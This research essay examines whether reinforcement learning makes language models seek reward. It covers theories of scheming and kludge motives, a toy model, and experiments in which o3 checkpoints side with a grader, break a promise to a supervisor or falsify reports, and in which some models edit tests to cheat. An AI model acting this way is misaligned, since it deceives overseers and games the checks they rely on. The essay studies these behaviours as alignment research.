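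This shows that high reward does not require reward-seeking, even after very long training, but reward-seeking could still be likely. If a model thinks about how its answers will be scored and this leads to better scores, training can strengthen that thinking. Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints in situations designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

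### Different motives with equal rewards

The coding model might write a program to produce good code, to pass the tests, or to get a high score. If the tests are sound, all three motives can lead to the same program and the same reward. Which motive prevails after training then depends on how common each was at the start, as with two equally good styles of program.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three types of motive that can lead a model to get the maximum reward. The first is a desire for reward itself, or for something close to it, such as having its behaviour reinforced. The second is scheming, in which the model pursues a different long-term goal and gets reward so that it keeps its influence after training. The third is what they call a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce the best behaviour on every training task. Even unlimited pressure towards reward would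 not by itself determine which type a model develops.

Other influences help decide, and they point in different directions:

- A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones.
- Narrow habits need less reasoning, so they may be faster.
- Many different long-term goals could lead to scheming, which is a reason to expect schemers.
- Pretraining makes some motives more likely from the start.

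Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the result depends on both initial probabilities and new evidence. They do not expect training to push even dangerously capable models all the way to maximum reward.

A schemer, a model that behaves exactly as training requires in order to protect an unusual long-term preference, could keep that preference because it pursued reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest how the preference might be lost. If pursuing reward is always the right move in training, the model never uses the part of its reasoning that would lead it to stop, and training might simplify that part away. They offer this as one possible influence and have not tested it.

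They also explain why a kludge might not last. A model facing a new kind of task may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what would score well. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the general motive behind that reasoning. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one motive for each kind could be enough.

The motive a developer intends a model to have is at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. If a faulty test accepts only a wrong program, a model motivated to write good code will fail it, while a model motivated to get a high score may pass. More training on such tests would favour reward-seeking over the intended motive, but more training on sound tests would not.

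*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) makes the related point that reward constrains a model's actions more tightly than its motives, so a developer may be able to shape motives without giving up reward. But the post also warns that a model's character could drift a long way once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining. Networks such as AlphaGo Zero can become superhuman through reward alone, so heavy training might also create motives in a language model that do not belong to any persona.

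All of this concerns selection on behaviour. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own goals might revise them in ways one could not predict from its training rewards.

### What evolution left in human tastes

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human tastes to argue that strong selection can leave strange preferences. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a liking for sweet food helped because sugar provides energy. But people did not come to want descendants, or even energy, above everything else. They invented ice cream, and then sweeteners such as sucralose, which provide almost no energy.

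This is good evidence against the idea that selection for one quantity must produce a mind that wants only that quantity. It is weaker evidence that traits with no effect on success survive. A sweet tooth was useful for most of human history, and it stopped being a reliable guide to nutrition only when people could make new foods. It is therefore more like running right in CoinRun than like the coding model's plumbing metaphors. Sweeteners are also so recent that selection has had few generations to act on how people respond to them.

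Yudkowsky and Soares see such leftovers as a danger. They expect a highly capable AI to have preferences that nobody chose, and to pursue them in ways that leave no room for people. If they are right, a model that keeps its odd preferences through heavy training is no safer than one that seeks only reward. A strong preference about how the world should be might lead to this outcome, though a harmless verbal habit would not.

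### A toy model of general and narrow motives

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how varied tasks could help a rare general motive overtake many narrow ones. It sorts every answer by type: those that come from reasoning about reward and those that don't. Training can raise a model's average reward by making the more successful type more common, or by making either type more successful.

In a simplified version, reward-seeking answers always succeed, and other answers succeed with probability b. If p is the share of reward-seeking answers, the expected reward is p + (1 − p)b. A small gradient step then raises two quantities:

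- the log-odds of reward-seeking, in proportion to p(1 − p)(1 − b)
- the log-odds that an ordinary answer succeeds, in proportion to (1 − p)b(1 − b)

Suppose 1 per cent of answers are reward-seeking at the start and ordinary answers succeed half the time. Reward-seeking then grows at a rate of about 0.005, while ordinary skill improves at about 0.25, 50 times as fast. By the time 99 per cent of all answers succeed, only 1.1 per cent are reward-seeking. Reward-seeking then has almost no advantage left, because ordinary answers nearly always succeed.

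The outcome changes if the model trains on many kinds of task and an increase in reward-seeking on one kind carries over fully to the others, while ordinary skill has to improve separately on each. With 20 kinds of task, training then pushes reward-seeking 20 times as much relative to ordinary skill.

| Kinds of task | Share of reward-seeking answers once 99% of all answers succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
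| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 50 | 95% |

The change is abrupt because a motive gets more reinforcement as it becomes more common, so its growth speeds up. If reward-seeking began at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would need about ten times as many kinds of task to reach the same share. A motive that starts out rarer also needs more varied tasks in the full model in *Physics of RL*, where reward-seeking answers can become more successful.

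The result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. If a tenth of each gain in ordinary skill carried over to the other kinds of task, training on 20 kinds would leave reward-seeking at only 1.6 per cent in the simplified version. Real skills often carry over. Learning to check a program for missing cases helps with many kinds of programming, and arithmetic helps with physics and accounting. Varied training could therefore favour broad skills instead of reward-seeking.

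The model also assumes that reward-seeking answers do better to begin with. Knowing that a grader will run hidden tests may prompt the coding model to check its work, but it won't teach it how to write the program. Reward-seeking has a clearer advantage when the grader is flawed or hard to satisfy by ordinary means.

The toy model also does not track any other traits. It describes competition between ways of earning reward, which leaves out jokes that have no effect on reward. If 95 per cent of answers come from reasoning about reward, any number of those answers could still contain jokes.

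### Giving o3 opposed beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in a real training run. They had a language model write fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader favours one coding style and users favour the opposite. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader favours, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

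The documents had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with someone else's. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues described only one authority's preference at a time, and models often assumed that other authorities shared it. A change in style could therefore have been an attempt to please users.

The study used three harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The documents described the preferences of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of authorities in both directions for each choice. The four checkpoints came from one o3 training run, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

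On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whichever other authority the grader conflicted with in the documents. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing any claim in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

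Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then use it anyway. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
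|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Even without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the documents did not create the behaviour. Documents claiming that the grader rewarded honesty removed most of it. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because both sets discussed honesty at length.

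To check the method, they trained copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one particular authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

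This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training developers normally add before release, so the numbers were not measured on the o3 that customers used.

There are signs of something similar in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represented more exploitable training environments differently from less exploitable ones, and that this difference grew during training. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader lowered its reward, so the representation was helping the model score well.

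### An attempt with OLMo 3

A participant in ARENA 9.0, an AI safety course, tried to reproduce the effect in OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear, as vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

One possible reason is that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) reports that about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be taking a test. SFT had made these remarks more common, DPO had nearly eliminated them, and RLVR brought them back. So RLVR affects how OLMo 3 thinks about evaluation, but noticing a test is different from siding with the grader, and a longer run might increase one without the other.

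OLMo 3 had also been through preference training before RLVR, which could have strengthened its tendency to serve users. o3 is more capable, so it may have a clearer idea of what a grader is and how the documents relate to its own training. The small gap in the original Kimi K2.5 shows that the method can give very different results for different models, even before any training in reward hacking.

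The fine-tuning also differed, with vigji training small adapters and Højmark and colleagues changing all of o3's weights. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

A null result with this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a poor setup could hide reward-seeking in a new model. To check for this, researchers could train a copy of OLMo 3 to please its grader and then apply the same documents. A null result in the ordinary model would be much more convincing if the measurements detected reward-seeking in that copy.

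### Reward-seeking alongside other traits

A rise in reward-seeking does not show that other traits disappeared. Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences a model followed when these conflicted. They did not count its jokes, offer it a choice of tasks or test whether it could stay in character. A model that always uses double quotation marks when it believes the grader wants them may still have its own preference when it has no such belief.

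The o3 run provides a little evidence that reward-seeking and odd habits can coexist. The misplaced words in o3's reasoning, such as "disclaim", appeared during the same capabilities training, and there is no sign that the grading required them. Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. If so, reward-seeking has become widespread while heavily trained models still have recognizable styles, and one family kept mentioning goblins.

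Reward-seeking can also be partial or limited to certain situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might think about graders when it works as a coding agent but not in ordinary chat. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) uses "fitness-seeking" for a broader group of motives, including the desires for reward and for being deployed. It attributes much of the risk to AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. It also warns that these motives may be unstable, since one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal during its work and pass it on to other copies through shared memory. If so, even a model that training had reduced to reward-seeking might not stay that way.

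A reward-seeking model could still lose traits in a way that an ordinary model would not, because its beliefs about reward could affect its manner more than the reward itself did. If the coding model came to believe that graders dislike jokes, it might stop joking even though its actual reward ignored them, and it might joke more if it believed that graders enjoy them. Similarly, the model that OpenAI rewarded for beneficial traits in 5 per cent of a training run might have kept them up partly because it expected graders to look for them.

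Researchers could separate these possibilities by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would fine-tune copies of several checkpoints on documents claiming that the grader likes jokes, dislikes them or ignores them, and then count the jokes in each copy's code. If later checkpoints joked less only when the documents claimed that the grader dislikes jokes, reward-seeking would be suppressing the trait. If they also joked less when the documents claimed that the grader ignores jokes, training would have weakened the habit itself.
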